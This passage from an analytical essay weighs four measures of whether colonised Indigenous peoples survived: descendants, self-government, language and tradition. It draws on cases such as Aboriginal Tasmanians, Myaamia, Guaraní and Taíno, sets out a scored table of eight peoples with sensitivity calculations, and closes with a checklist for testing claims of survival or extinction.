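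The question about purpose is the weakest part of the rule. The earlier practitioners are dead, and often the only record of what they thought is in the notes of outsiders like Linderman, or of missionaries who wanted the practice stopped. The answer also depends on how broadly a researcher describes the purpose. The old and new Sun Dances are both ways to ask spiritual powers for help, so a researcher who describes the purpose that broadly will score the dance as continued.

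The rule also doesn't measure how much each tradition matters. Without a full list of a people's traditions at contact, we can't calculate what share they kept. Even with one, a people that kept nine out of ten might have lost the one that gave the others their point. For Plenty Coups, war and the buffalo hunt seem to have had that role. A Crow born in 1950, with a clan, a language and a Sun Dance, might well have weighted the same traditions differently.

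## Peoples without their languages, and languages brought back

Crow children in the 1950s grew up speaking Crow, although much of the life their great-grandparents had described in it was over. Many other peoples have instead lost their language but survived as a people. Measuring survival by counting languages means classing these peoples as lost. It can also mean recording a survival that has little to do with the original people, if outsiders have taken up the language.

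### Tasmania after Truganini

Truganini (also spelled Trukanini), an Aboriginal woman from south-eastern Tasmania, died in Hobart in May 1876. During her life and long afterwards, white Australians called her the last Tasmanian and regarded her people as extinct. According to the National Portrait Gallery's *Trukanini*, somebody stole her skeleton from its grave, and the Tasmanian Museum later put it on display. Aboriginal Tasmanians had in fact survived, and by 1976 they had won a campaign to recover her remains. They cremated them and scattered the ashes in the channel near her country.

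In the 2021 census, 30,186 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Tasmania* (2022) reports that only 178 of them, or 0.6%, used an Indigenous language at home. Nala Mansell of the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre disputes the larger figure, and told the broadcaster SBS that over 20,000 of these people have no Aboriginal ancestry. Births alone are unlikely to explain the rise in their share of the state's population from 4.0% in 2011 to 5.4% in 2021, so some of them probably began to identify as Indigenous only recently. But even on Mansell's figure, there are up to 10,000 Aboriginal Tasmanians.

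Some Tasmanian Aboriginal people now use palawa kani, a language that Truganini did not speak. Her ancestors may have had anywhere from eight to 16 languages, and nobody wrote down enough of any one to rebuild it. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's *About palawa kani, the language of Tasmanian Aborigines* explains that people at community workshops in 1993 and 1994 therefore decided to combine words from as many of the languages as possible. The Centre's researchers had word lists by more than twenty Europeans, who spelled what they heard by the rules of English, French or Danish. The researchers also had over 200 words, phrases and song fragments that families had remembered into the twentieth century, and a faint recording of Fanny Cochrane Smith, an Aboriginal woman, singing traditional songs in 1899.

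For each word, the researchers compare all the spellings, convert them into phonetic symbols and work out the most likely original sounds, giving more weight to recorders who have proved reliable. One colonial official wrote the name of the Mersey River as "tollumenergully", which the researchers reconstructed as *tulaminakali*. They have to be just as careful with meanings. Some people now use as a greeting a phrase that a surgeon wrote down at Wybalenna, a settlement where Aboriginal people were dying of introduced diseases. The Centre thinks it meant something like "Hello, I'm sick".

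The Centre at first expected to borrow palawa kani's grammar from English, but its researchers found plurals, suffixes and a different word order in the old records and adopted those. Children now learn the language from an early age. A count of the languages spoken at contact should still list none of them as continuing, because palawa kani draws on many of them and is not a continuation of any single one.

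### English in Ireland, Guaraní in Paraguay

The Irish have their own state and a firm sense of national identity, but nearly all of them use English in daily life. Irish was already in decline when emigration during the Famine of the 1840s and schooling in English made the loss much faster, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. In the 2022 census, 1.87 million people, about 40% of the population, said they could speak Irish. But Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that almost 473,000 of them never spoke it, and only 71,968, about 1.5% of the population, spoke it every day outside the education system. Of those who said they could speak Irish, 10% said they spoke it very well and 55% said they did not speak it well.

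In Wales, 20% of people can speak Welsh, half the Irish figure, but around 10% of adults aged 25 and over say they speak it every day. The Journal says the 10% is probably too high because people tend to exaggerate their Welsh to interviewers. Even so, Welsh has far more daily speakers relative to population than Irish does.

Irish parents still pass the Irish language on to some children. *Will Indigenous Languages Survive?* (Walsh, 2005) quotes an estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 native speakers, many of them young. If those families all switched to English, the Irish would no longer count as a surviving people by the language measure. Many people in Dublin would mourn the language, but none would conclude that they were no longer Irish.

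Paraguay has the opposite pattern. In a 2024 household survey, 38.7% of people aged five and over spoke both Guaraní and Spanish at home, 30% spoke mainly Guaraní and 28.5% mainly Spanish, according to The Asunción Times' *New Survey Highlights The Most Common Languages Spoken In Paraguay*. A press release from OEI (2025), an organisation of Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries, gives the same percentages but says the 30% speak *only* Guaraní. Either way, more than two-thirds of those surveyed speak an Indigenous language at home.

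Few of these Guaraní speakers are Indigenous. The survey left out Indigenous communities, and Minority Rights Group's *Paraguay* puts the whole Indigenous population at 140,206 in 2022, or 2.3%. Guaraní spread to everyone else partly because few Spanish women came to the colony, and many Spanish men had children with Guaraní women, who raised the children in Guaraní. The descendants of those families mostly regard themselves as Paraguayans. Because the language spread beyond the people who first spoke it, its survival doesn't show that they survived as a people.

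Six of Paraguay's 19 Indigenous peoples, including the Mbya and the Aché, speak languages of the Guaraní family, and a researcher can grade each of those languages separately. But other Indigenous peoples shift to the national form, Paraguayan Guaraní. The Rio Times reports that 49.3% of Indigenous Paraguayans aged five and over have their own people's language as their first, and that 48.9% speak Paraguayan Guaraní. The Enlhet's ancestral language belongs to a different language family, so an Enlhet household that takes up Guaraní loses its language as much as one that takes up Spanish.

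### Myaamia from manuscripts

Daryl Baldwin had worked in construction for ten years and gone back to college when he came across some pages in Myaamia that had belonged to his late grandfather. He travelled to Indiana and Oklahoma to look for speakers and found none. The World's *How the Miami Tribe got its language back* (2016) describes how he and his wife Karen began teaching themselves the language in the early 1990s and raised their four children with it. They had already been considering homeschooling as a way to pass on their values, he recalls in *Family, Tribe, and the Revitalization of the Myaamia Language* (2024), an essay for the magazine Humanities.

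The revival of Myaamia relied on a large archive of manuscripts that the linguist David Costa had found during his doctoral research. The manuscripts date from the late 1600s to the 1960s, according to an assessment brief from Miami University, the Ohio university that houses the tribe's Myaamia Center. French missionaries wrote the earliest ones and often failed to mark distinctions that matter in Myaamia, such as vowel length. Costa could recover many of these distinctions from later records and from related languages that still had speakers. Baldwin took a master's degree in linguistics so that he could do such work himself.

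Researchers then put the scans, transcriptions and translations into a database, the Indigenous Languages Digital Archive, which supplies a public online dictionary. The tribe's teachers use the dictionary to make lessons and materials for all ages, including for children's summer programmes. Aacimotaatiiyankwi's *How We Revitalize the Myaamia Language* (2025), a post on a Miami community blog, reports that the work has yielded over 100,000 words and phrases. Every stage is slow because a learner who wants to know how to say something has no older speaker to ask and must hope that a missionary recorded it.

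Nobody has published a careful count of speakers. Khare, in *Breathing new life into language*, a personal page by a member of the tribe, puts the number at more than 100. Leonard, in *Eradicating the e-Word*, reports that many Miami adults speak the language and that some children acquire it at home. The tribe has several thousand citizens, so a hundred speakers would be a few per cent at most. "Speaker" can also mean anything from someone who greets relatives in Myaamia to someone who can argue in it. The Miami University brief describes the language as a source of identity first and a means of communication second, as people become more proficient. Measured by identity, the revival has gone further than the number of speakers suggests. Baldwin (2026), in *Reflecting on Myaamia Language Revitalization Efforts*, expects that younger Miami will find it hard to believe the language was ever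 absent.

Modern Myaamia is bound to differ from the language of 1800. Nearly everyone who learns it already speaks English and needs to talk about phones and college. Leonard considers this mixture of old and new normal, and criticizes outsiders for expecting Indigenous languages, but not English, to stay as they were.

### Kaurna, Wampanoag and Hebrew

The Kaurna are the Aboriginal people of the Adelaide plains in South Australia. Two German missionaries, Christian Teichelmann and Clamor Schürmann, published a grammar and vocabulary of the Kaurna language in 1840. According to New Internationalist, the last fluent speaker, a woman named Ivaritji, died in 1929. The Office for the Arts estimates that nobody then spoke Kaurna for nearly 60 years. In the 1980s Kaurna people campaigned for an Aboriginal school that would teach Aboriginal languages. They have since worked with the linguists Rob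 Amery and Jane Simpson to turn the missionaries' records into material for classes.

The Office for the Arts outlines how language revival usually proceeds in Australia. A community gathers the records, settles who may make decisions, works out the sounds and chooses a spelling. It then moves on to grammar and useful phrases, invents missing words, and finally produces dictionaries and lessons. Kaurna needed many new words. The records had number words only up to four, so the revivers made the next ones from the names that Kaurna parents used to give children by order of birth. *Mukarntu*, "computer", joins the words for brain and lightning.

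Buckskin and colleagues, a group of Kaurna teachers and linguists, include the account of a man who learned the language as an adult, helped Amery teach a class in 2008, and taught it alone from 2009. He was soon teaching both adults and children as young as kindergarten age, who could not read, so he had to be able to speak Kaurna without notes. Reliable figures for fluent speakers are hard to find, but Kaurna clearly has many more learners than people who could speak only Kaurna for a day.

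Jessie Little Doe Baird started with even less help when she co-founded a project in 1993 to revive Wampanoag, also called Wôpanâak, in Massachusetts. The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025) recounts that she had historic documents but no elders to ask and no training in linguistics. She enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and built a grammar using related languages. She later raised her youngest daughter in Wampanoag from birth.

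Hebrew is the only language that has gone from no native speakers to millions of them. People stopped speaking it in everyday life more than 1,500 years ago and began again after 1880, in what became Israel. The Office for the Arts points out that modern Hebrew is very different from the Hebrew of the Old Testament, and some linguists think the first generations of speakers, most of whom grew up with Yiddish, changed it so much that it is partly a new language. The revival had two advantages that the Miami and the Kaurna lacked: Jews had never stopped reading, writing and praying in Hebrew, and immigrants from dozens of countries needed a common language.

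### Leonard's case against "extinct"

Leonard rejects the comparison of languages with extinct species because using a language is an activity that people can resume if they have records of it and the freedom to learn. He reports that some scholars kept calling Myaamia extinct after Miami families had begun to speak it at home.

His second complaint is that calling a language extinct suggests that whatever happened to its speakers is over, even though others still hold the land and the effects of the boarding schools can pass from parents to children. He also dislikes the common question of what "we" lose when a language dies, because "we" usually means scientists and the general public.

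A sceptic can reply that most dormant languages have never regained native speakers. In *Current perspectives on awakening languages*, Pérez Báez and Spence cite a global survey that received 245 responses and found revivals of 33 languages that had been wholly or almost wholly out of use. That number is equal to about 5% of the 639 languages without native speakers in the 2013 catalogue. The survey certainly missed some revivals, because it received no reports of them from Africa or Asia, and most of the once-dormant languages of the United States and Canada now have revivals. But a revival can consist of a weekly class, and few children grow up with the language even in the oldest revivals, such as those of Manx and Cornish.

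The last step in reviving a language is restoring its natural transmission from parents to children, and this is hard even when the language never lost its native speakers, as with Māori. Both the community and the government of New Zealand invested heavily in Māori. Yet the linguist Bernard Spolsky, whom Walsh quotes, concluded in 2003 that these efforts had halted the loss of the language without restoring that transmission. Revival is harder still for a people that starts from manuscripts.

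All this is a good reason not to expect any particular dormant language to have native speakers again soon, but it doesn't justify calling the language "extinct". A researcher who writes "dormant since 1962, revival since 1995, some children learning at home" records the same failure to regain many speakers without telling the community that it is wasting its time.

### Did the speakers choose to stop?

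In 1992 Peter Ladefoged, a phonetician who spent much of his career recording small languages, set off the best-known dispute over choice in language loss. He had asked a speaker of Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers in Kenya, whether his teenage sons spoke it. The man said they understood it but spoke only Swahili. He was smiling, and seemed proud that they had been to school. Ladefoged asked who he was to say the man was wrong. The linguist Salikoko Mufwene has since argued more generally that people keep or drop a language as they adapt to their work, towns and neighbours, usually without intending any language to disappear. Neither scholar denied that colonial governments did terrible things.

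The anthropologist Gerald Roche, whom Leonard quotes, answers that speakers of such languages have repeatedly explained that they lost them through oppression, stigma and exclusion, and that scholars have not listened. Davis (2017), in *Resisting rhetorics of language endangerment*, compares language transmission to a moving object in Newton's physics. Parents keep teaching their children their language until an outside force stops them, so that force needs explaining.

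Both sides can agree on many of the facts. Miami elders recalled that they had not passed the language on because they feared their children would face discrimination. That was a sensible choice and also a result of oppression. The two sides disagree about what those parents would have done without the threat, and several kinds of evidence bear on that question.

Policy is the easiest to check, because laws have dates. If parents stopped using a language soon after a school began punishing its use, and parents in similar villages without a school did not, the punishment probably mattered. Feir's and Gregg's studies of boarding schools come close to this design and found lasting losses of language or traditional activities. Peoples divided by a border offer another comparison. Walsh notes that the Ojibwe in Canada have more resources for their language than those in the United States. If both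 groups lost the language at the same rate, resources would seem to matter little.

Wages are harder to interpret. An economist could compare people who speak only the dominant language with people who speak both. If the two groups earn the same, parents have no job-related reason to drop the other language, as Leonard argues about English and Myaamia. Many people in Paraguay speak two languages at home, which suggests that parents need not drop one. Parents may still do so if they believe that two languages will confuse a child, as teachers in many countries used to tell them.

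Stated wishes are good evidence only when people could safely have wished for something else. In the tribe's archives, Leonard found the recollections of an old Miami woman who had been a boarding-school pupil soon after 1900. She said that the school had done the Indian children "just a lot of good" and fondly remembered the apple pie they had on Sundays, but she had forgotten Myaamia. Ladefoged's Dahalo speaker may have been sincere too, but one conversation with a visiting professor cannot show how his sons came to speak only Swahili. Roche's evidence has a selection problem, since people who gave up a language without regret seldom join a campaign to revive it.

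Small languages can last where there is little pressure to give them up. Walsh cites linguists who find that many in the Pacific are in no immediate danger, and that African languages with fewer than 50,000 speakers are often quite stable. In northern Australia, a very small group keeps up Gurr-goni because children are supposed to learn their father's language. Their mothers, who mostly come from other groups, learn it and teach it to them. Being small and having multilingual neighbours is evidently not enough to end a language. These cases also count against the idea that people drop small languages simply because large ones are more useful, since small languages should then be in decline nearly everywhere.

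Mufwene explains the African cases by economic incentives. Europeans settled in North America and Australia in large numbers and drew the survivors into an English-speaking economy, whereas most Africans under colonial rule had little to gain by giving up their own languages. This is plausible, but the settler colonies were also where governments removed children most systematically, so incentives and force went together. The spread of Greek and Latin doesn't separate their effects either. Walsh reports an estimate that about 60 languages were spoken around the Mediterranean in 100 BCE and that only ten survived. The others disappeared without residential schools, but Rome had conquered and enslaved many of their speakers.

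The clearest cases of language shift without force are those of immigrants, such as Arabic-speaking families in Sweden, and of people like Misael, the Machiguenga archer who moved to town for a better school. They show that the adaptation Ladefoged and Mufwene describe does happen. For the Miami, the Kaurna and the Tasmanians, the record of removal, punishment and killing is so extensive that "adaptation" explains very little about why they lost their languages. Elsewhere the reasons may differ from one village to the next. Pérez Báez and Spence add recent evidence that people go to great trouble to learn dormant languages although no job requires them. Some say they want to give their children a choice that earlier generations did not have. However, these learners already speak English, so their decision does not show what their great-grandparents would have done when English was scarce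 and valuable.

### Which way the language measure errs

Tasmania, Ireland and Paraguay are famous because the language measure fails there, so they cannot show how often it fails. Brazil's 2022 census gives a rough idea. Peters and Loschi report that it counted 391 peoples and 295 languages. If each people had at most one of these languages and no two peoples shared one, 96 peoples, or about a quarter, would have none. The true proportion is lower because some peoples share a language, and higher because some speak several. More peoples would count as having lost their language if the measure required children to be learning it, since the census needed only a single speaker.

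The gap is wider when we count individuals. According to figures from Australia's 2014–15 survey, about half of Indigenous adults identified with a clan, tribal or language group but did not mainly speak an Indigenous language at home.

A language count rarely overstates how many peoples still regard themselves as peoples. It could do so where outsiders have taken up a language, but Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, describes Guaraní as the only Indigenous language in the Americas that a majority of a country's non-Indigenous people speak. Nheengatu, which several Amazonian peoples adopted in place of their own languages, is a smaller example. Its error is to give too low a figure, in Brazil perhaps by a quarter. Omon, the Oroqen grandmother who judges identity by language, would not call the low figure an error.

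The error can also last for centuries. The Miami went about thirty years without speakers of their language, so a researcher who waited would have seen it return. Jews went more than 1,500 years without using Hebrew at home, speaking Yiddish, Ladino, Arabic and many other languages instead, and throughout that time a count based on Hebrew would have listed them as a people that had not survived.

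## Setting the measures side by side

Peoples such as the Irish and the Miami show that the measures can disagree, but not by how much. For that, a researcher has to score the same peoples on all four. The table below does this for eight peoples as they stood in 2026, with one rule for each measure:

- *Descendants*: living people identify as members.
- *Self-government*: a body that members choose makes rules that bind them as members, or controls land where many of them live.
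- *Language*: some children are growing up with it, and the chain of speakers has never broken.
- *Tradition*: members teach the young at least one practice from before contact.

| People | Descendants | Self-government | Language | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Beothuk | No | No | No | No |
| Crow | Yes | Yes | Yes (disputed) | Yes |
| Miami (Myaamia) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
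| Navajo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pitjantjatjara | Yes | Yes (disputed) | Yes | Yes |
| Taíno | Yes (disputed) | No | No | Yes (disputed) |
| Yahgan | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Survival rate** | **7 of 8 (88%)** | **4 of 8 (50%)** | **3 of 8 (38%)** | **7 of 8 (88%)** |

The Beothuk hunted and fished on the island of Newfoundland, off eastern Canada. European crews and settlers took over the coast where the Beothuk caught salmon and seabirds. Many Beothuk died of hunger or tuberculosis, and others were killed. Shanawdithit, the last Beothuk known to the settlers, died in 1829.

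The Yahgan travelled by canoe among the islands around Cape Horn. The latest censuses of Chile and Argentina counted 1,433 of them. Cristina Calderón, the last native speaker of their language, died on 16 February 2022. People often called her the last full-blooded Yahgan, although she had ten children. Some Yahgan still weave rush baskets as she did.

The Taíno lived in the Bahamas and on the large Caribbean islands when Columbus arrived in 1492. Their language went out of use by the seventeenth century, but many people in Puerto Rico, the Dominican Republic and New York now identify as Taíno.

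Aboriginal Tasmanians pass the test of tradition because women still string shell necklaces, as they did before the British came. They fail the test of self-government because few of them live on the land their elected council holds. The Pitjantjatjara pass that test because they and their neighbours own about 100,000 square kilometres of South Australia and elect the board that decides who may enter.

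These eight peoples are only illustrative. Several are here because people argue about them, so the rates can't be generalised to colonised peoples as a whole. Even in a random sample of eight, three survivors would be compatible with a true survival rate from about 9% to 76%.

With so few peoples, each changed score moves a rate by 12.5 percentage points.

| What changes | Measure | Original rate | New rate |
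|---|---|---|---|
| Today's Taíno do not count as the same people | Descendants and tradition | 88% | 75% |
| Control of land is not enough without power to make laws for members | Self-government | 50% | 38% |
| No child is growing up with Crow | Language | 38% | 25% |
| Revived languages count | Language | 38% | 50% |
| Most children must speak the language | Language | 38% | 13% |

The Crow score is open to doubt because the linguist Randolph Graczyk wrote in 2007 that some children were still learning Crow first, while other observers have found almost none who were. The language rate also depends on the date chosen. If one native speaker were enough for a language to count as surviving, the rate would have been 50% on the day before Calderón died and 38% on the day after.

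The tradition rule is the easiest to pass, since it requires only one practice and allows interruptions. If it required proof of continuity, as the language rule does, the Miami and perhaps others could fail. Only the Crow, the Navajo and the Pitjantjatjara pass all four tests.

### Taíno ancestry in DNA

A researcher who doubts what people say about their identity might look at their DNA instead. *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues, 2020) analysed DNA from 174 people who lived in the Caribbean and Venezuela between about 3,100 and 400 years ago, along with 89 people from earlier studies. It then modelled present-day islanders' DNA as a mixture of Indigenous, European and African ancestry. The Indigenous share averaged about 14% in Puerto Rico, 6% in the Dominican Republic and 4% in Cuba.

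At least some of this ancestry is local, rather than inherited from Indigenous people whom colonists moved from the mainland. The team found a branch of maternal DNA that seems to be unique to the Caribbean, both in ancient islanders and in a living Puerto Rican. *Origins and genetic legacies of the Caribbean Taino* had already reached a similar conclusion by comparing one ancient genome with modern ones.

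Jorge Baracutei Estevez, who leads a Taíno organisation, gives a much higher figure in *Meet the survivors of a ‘paper genocide’* (Estevez, 2019), where he puts the share of Puerto Ricans with Native American mitochondrial DNA at 61%. This is compatible with an average Indigenous ancestry of 14%, because people inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers. Twenty generations back, roughly in Columbus's time, a family tree has about a million places, many of them filled by the same people. Mitochondrial DNA comes from only one of those places, so someone can carry a Taíno woman's mitochondrial DNA and have almost no other Indigenous ancestry.

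Counting descendants by maternal DNA would produce very large numbers. *Recovering mitochondrial DNA lineages of extinct Amerindian nations* (Gonçalves, Parra and colleagues, 2010) reports that at least 50 million Brazilians carry Indigenous maternal lineages, about thirty times the number who identified as Indigenous in Brazil's 2022 census. The team looked for lineages of the Botocudo, whom it calls extinct, among 173 people in a village on former Botocudo land. But the Krenak, who live in the same state, are descendants of the Botocudo and regard themselves as a people. DNA can therefore identify descendants who are unaware of their ancestry, and a researcher who relies on the word "extinct" can overlook people who know they are descendants.

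The Beothuk score could change on similar evidence. Mi'kmaq people in Newfoundland have oral traditions of Beothuk ancestors, and in 2020 the geneticist Steven Carr reported a close match between the mitochondrial DNA of a Beothuk man and that of a living person. Such a match shows a shared maternal ancestor, who may have lived long before the Beothuk met Europeans. If any biological descendant is enough, the Beothuk may well have survived, and the rate in the table would be 100%. But most people who ask whether the Beothuk survived want to know whether anyone still lives as a member of a Beothuk community, and nobody does. Fernandes and colleagues warn against confusing genetic ancestry with identity.

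### People who change their census answer

Self-identification has the opposite weakness, since the number can change without anyone being born or dying. Estevez uses the term "paper genocide" for the disappearance of Indians from Puerto Rico's colonial records. A late-eighteenth-century census listed about 2,300 Indians, and the 1802 census listed none. He argues that Indigenous people continued to appear in wills, marriage records and birth records. They had not all died within a few years, so officials must have put many of them in other categories.

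In Puerto Rico, by contrast, the number of people who gave their race as American Indian rose from 13,336 in 2000 to 19,510 in 2010. ICT's *More Puerto Ricans Identify Themselves as Indian According to Latest Census* reports that some islanders attribute the rise to growing awareness of Taíno roots, and others to a wish to assert an identity apart from both Spain and the United States. By 2020, over 92,000 Puerto Ricans identified as Indigenous, according to Brown Political Review's *Beyond Paper Genocide*.

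But answers about race in general have been unstable in Puerto Rico. *Puerto Rico ponders race amid surprising census results* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) reported that the number of people identifying as white fell by almost 80% in the same decade. The historian Gabriel Haslip-Viera, who regards Taíno survival as a myth, had already objected to reading much into the 2010 figure. In *Rejoinder to Roberto “Mukaro” Borrero’s A Taíno Response to…* (2011), he pointed out that the figure was less than 1% of the island's population and that critics thought the census imposed American ideas of race.

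The best evidence on how often people change their answers comes from the mainland. *Dynamics of Race* (Liebler, Bhaskar and Rastogi, 2014) linked the 2000 and 2010 census records of 3.1 million people who had reported American Indian or Alaska Native as a race at least once. Among non-Hispanic people who had ever given it as their only race, 47% gave a different answer in the other census. Among those who were Hispanic or gave several races, more than 85% did. By comparison, *America's Churning Races* (2014) found that about 6% of all people in the linked records changed their answer on race or Hispanic origin.

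Between the two censuses, about 158,000 non-Hispanic people in the linked records switched from American Indian alone to white alone, while 173,000 switched the other way. Most of these changes cancel out, so comparing the census totals would show a difference of only 15,000. The movement is too large to dismiss, even though the linked records are not nationally representative, partly because they leave out people without a Social Security number.

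People change their answers for many reasons. A teenager whose parents filled in the form in 2000 may have filled it in herself in 2010. Others move, marry, learn something about their family, or struggle to fit a mixed background into the boxes. Liebler and colleagues found that people who reported a tribe or lived in an American Indian area were more likely to give the same answer twice. This suggests that changes are rarer among people with ties to a particular community, the group that matters most for judging whether a people survived.

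Australia's Northern Territory, where many Aboriginal people live in remote communities, fits that pattern. *New Population and Life Expectancy Estimates for the Indigenous Population* reports linked answers from the 2006 and 2011 censuses. About 95% of people who answered both times and identified as Indigenous at least once gave the same answer in both censuses. The sample is small, at 1,500 people, and the contrast would probably be weaker in Sydney or Hobart.

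The wording of the census form also affects the count. In 2020 the American census added "Aztec" and "Maya" as printed examples under American Indian. The number of people who gave a Latin American Indian group as their only race rose by 345% in ten years, to 766,112, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The bureau's *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Census Population for More Than 200 New Detailed* (2023) shows that "Aztec" became the largest single answer of any Indigenous group, with 387,122 people, ahead of Navajo. These figures are not a literal measure of the relative size of the two peoples.

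For most peoples in the table, none of this affects the yes-or-no score. The Navajo, for example, have living members whether the census counts 300,000 or 400,000 of them. The Taíno are harder to score because people dispute whether today's Taíno continue the old people or have revived its name. Some say their grandparents told them they were Taíno, or told them to keep it secret. Such families could form an unbroken line, but others came to the identity through books, festivals or DNA tests.

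Their tradition score raises the same problem. *The Renaissance of a Native Caribbean People* (Smithsonian Magazine, 2018) describes how people now see some rural Caribbean customs as transformed Taíno ones. Cassava bread does date from before Columbus, but neighbours who do not identify as Taíno bake it too, so it is better evidence that the practice survived than that the people did.

### Recognised tribes and sovereign ones

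In the United States, self-government can be checked against an official list, the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Indian Entities Recognized by and Eligible To Receive Services* (2026). It names 575 tribes, including the Crow, the Navajo Nation and the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma. About 40% of them are in Alaska.

The list has one entry for each government rather than for each people. At least 14 entries have "Pomo" in their names because the Pomo of northern California live in many separate communities, each with its own government. The Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara of North Dakota, by contrast, share one entry as the Three Affiliated Tribes. Calculating a survival rate from the list would require matching its entries to the political bodies that existed at contact, and nobody has a complete list of those.

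Recognition is also different from tribal sovereignty, which is older than the US Constitution. Recognition is the federal government's acknowledgement of a relationship with a tribe, which secures the tribe's powers and gives it access to federal services. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Recognition of Tribes* (2026) describes how Congress ended the recognition of about 109 tribes, mostly in the 1950s and 1960s. The Menominee of Wisconsin lost theirs in 1961 and regained it in 1973. They lost real powers in between, but they still met, argued and organised as a people, and their campaign got the law reversed.

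The Miami show how recognition can divide a people. The government recognises those whose ancestors it moved west, but in 1992 it turned down the Miami Nation of Indiana, the descendants of families who stayed. That group has asked to apply again under the 2025 rule. The table scores the Miami as self-governing because one of their two governments has legal powers, but this overstates how self-governing the Miami in Indiana are.

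A tribe may seem to have disappeared because officials stopped recording its members as Indian. In Virginia, a 1924 law allowed only "white" and "colored" as racial categories in official records, which later made it hard for tribes there to prove that outsiders had continued to identify them as Indian.

Recognition doesn't guarantee much power, either. Of 14 recognition laws that Congress passed between 1975 and 1988, ten limited the newly recognized tribe's sovereignty, for instance over hunting, fishing or jurisdiction. Three of the next ten laws did. Most Alaskan tribes have no reservation, so they govern members but little land. To compare real authority, a researcher would need to record separately whether a people can choose its own members, make and enforce laws, control land and raise money. Unlike many entries on the list, the Navajo Nation would score well on all four.

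### A few large peoples and many small ones

The table gives the Yahgan the same weight as the Navajo. Three-eighths of the peoples have a language that passes the test, but about three-quarters of all living members belong to those peoples. Many of these members do not speak the language, so the three-quarters figure is not a share of speakers. The seven peoples with living members have roughly 550,000 between them, of whom about 400,000 are Navajo. This total assumes that "Taíno" means the 92,000 people in Puerto Rico who identified as Indigenous.

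The choice of census category can change which people is the largest. Among those who gave American Indian as their only race in 2020, 14.6% were Navajo and 10.0% Cherokee. When the U.S. Census Bureau includes people who gave several races or groups, the Cherokee make up 23.8% and the Navajo 6.7%. Since a far larger share of Navajo speak their language, a language rate weighted by population would be much higher under the first definition.

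Weighting by present population has a worse fault: it gives a people with no survivors a weight of zero. The Beothuk, for example, drop out of the calculation, and the descendant rate is always 100%. The right weights are the populations at contact, though these figures are often guesses.

Estimates of the Taíno population differ by a factor of a hundred. Fernandes and colleagues based theirs on stretches of identical DNA that ancient individuals shared, which are longer and more common when people descend from a small pool of recent ancestors. The pool for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together was equivalent to about 3,100 breeding people. The total population is typically three to ten times larger, which gives 9,000 to 31,000 people, or up to about 80,000 at the top of the margin of error. Earlier writers had suggested hundreds of thousands or millions.

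Suppose the other seven peoples had 30,000 members in total at contact, half of them Crow, Navajo or Pitjantjatjara. With 30,000 Taíno, the weighted language rate is 15,000 out of 60,000, or 25%. With a million Taíno, it is 1.5%. Counting each people once avoids this problem and is better when the question is about peoples. If the question is what happened to most *persons* at contact, weighting by population is unavoidable, and the answer for the Caribbean has to be a very wide range.

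### The missing and the neighbours

The Beothuk are in the table because settlers wrote about them and Shanawdithit left drawings and words. If two peoples that vanished without any record were added to these eight, the descendant rate would fall from 88% to 70% and the language rate from 38% to 30%. Archaeologists can sometimes show that a region lost most of its inhabitants, but they can rarely tell how many peoples had lived there.

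Peoples under one government, like neighbouring languages, are not independent cases. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of cases:

effective cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of peoples and *r* measures how strongly their outcomes are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all have the same outcome). Twenty peoples with an *r* of 0.3 carry about as much information as three unrelated ones, so a forecaster who treats them as twenty independent cases will be far too confident.

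Three of the four peoples that meet the self-government measure live in the United States, where one body of law recognises tribes as governments. If each of the five regions in the table counts equally, the average pass rate falls from 50% to 30%. The United States scores 100%, Australia 50%, and Newfoundland, the Caribbean and the far south of South America zero. This correction is crude, but it shows how much the original rate depended on one country's policy.

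### Losses without Europeans

Some peoples and languages would have disappeared even if no European had crossed an ocean. Beginning at least 1,700 years ago, pottery-making farmers from South America replaced over 98% of the earlier inhabitants' ancestry on most of the large Caribbean islands. In the Arctic, the Thule, ancestors of today's Inuit, spread east from Alaska about 800 years ago. *Bidirectional dispersals during the peopling of the North American Arctic* reports that most genetic research supports a complete replacement of the earlier Dorset people, though some researchers think the two mixed. The Dorset also once lived on Newfoundland, and *Dorset Pre-Inuit and Beothuk foodways in Newfoundland, ca. AD 500-1829* dates their traces there to about the same time as the earliest traces of the Beothuk or their ancestors.

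The background rate is the share of peoples or languages that would have been lost anyway over the same period. If a researcher knew it, the share of loss due to colonisation would be easy to calculate:

loss due to colonisation = 1 − (observed survival ÷ survival expected without it)

About 48% of Australia's languages still had speakers by the 2014–15 survey, a raw loss of 52%. If one language in ten would have disappeared each century anyway, 79% would have lasted the 226 years from 1788, and colonisation ended 39% of those. If the background loss was only 1% a century, colonisation ended 51% of the languages that would otherwise have lasted. Only 5% of the languages met the strictest standard in 2018–19, and by that standard even the higher background rate lowers the loss only from 95% to 94%.

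Nobody knows the background rate. Replacements as sweeping as those in the Caribbean and the Arctic seem to have been rare, and even they did not reach everyone. In western Cuba, people with the older ancestry lived on for more than 2,500 years. Archaeologists can also mistake a change in style for the end of a people. On the south-east coast of what is now the Dominican Republic, pottery styles changed several times over more than a thousand years. Some scholars had taken such changes as signs of new arrivals, but Fernandes and colleagues found the same population throughout. New languages also form when groups drift apart, so a full comparison would count the languages that colonisation prevented as well as those it ended.

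The Thule and the Caribbean farmers belong in the background if the aim is to isolate the effect of European colonisation. But if the question is what happens when a people with better technology arrives, their arrivals are further cases.

### Checking someone else's claim

These questions will expose most of the weak points in a claim that colonised peoples "survived" or "were wiped out".

1. What survived: descendants, a government, a language or other traditions? If the claim mentions only "peoples" or "cultures", look at what the author actually counted.
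2. How little would have been enough? One ancestor, one elderly speaker and one craft are all very low thresholds.
3. Does the list of peoples date from contact or from today?
4. Does the figure count peoples or persons, and if persons, does it use their numbers at contact or now?
5. How many separate histories are there? Fifty peoples under one government may amount to only a few.
6. How many would have disappeared anyway?
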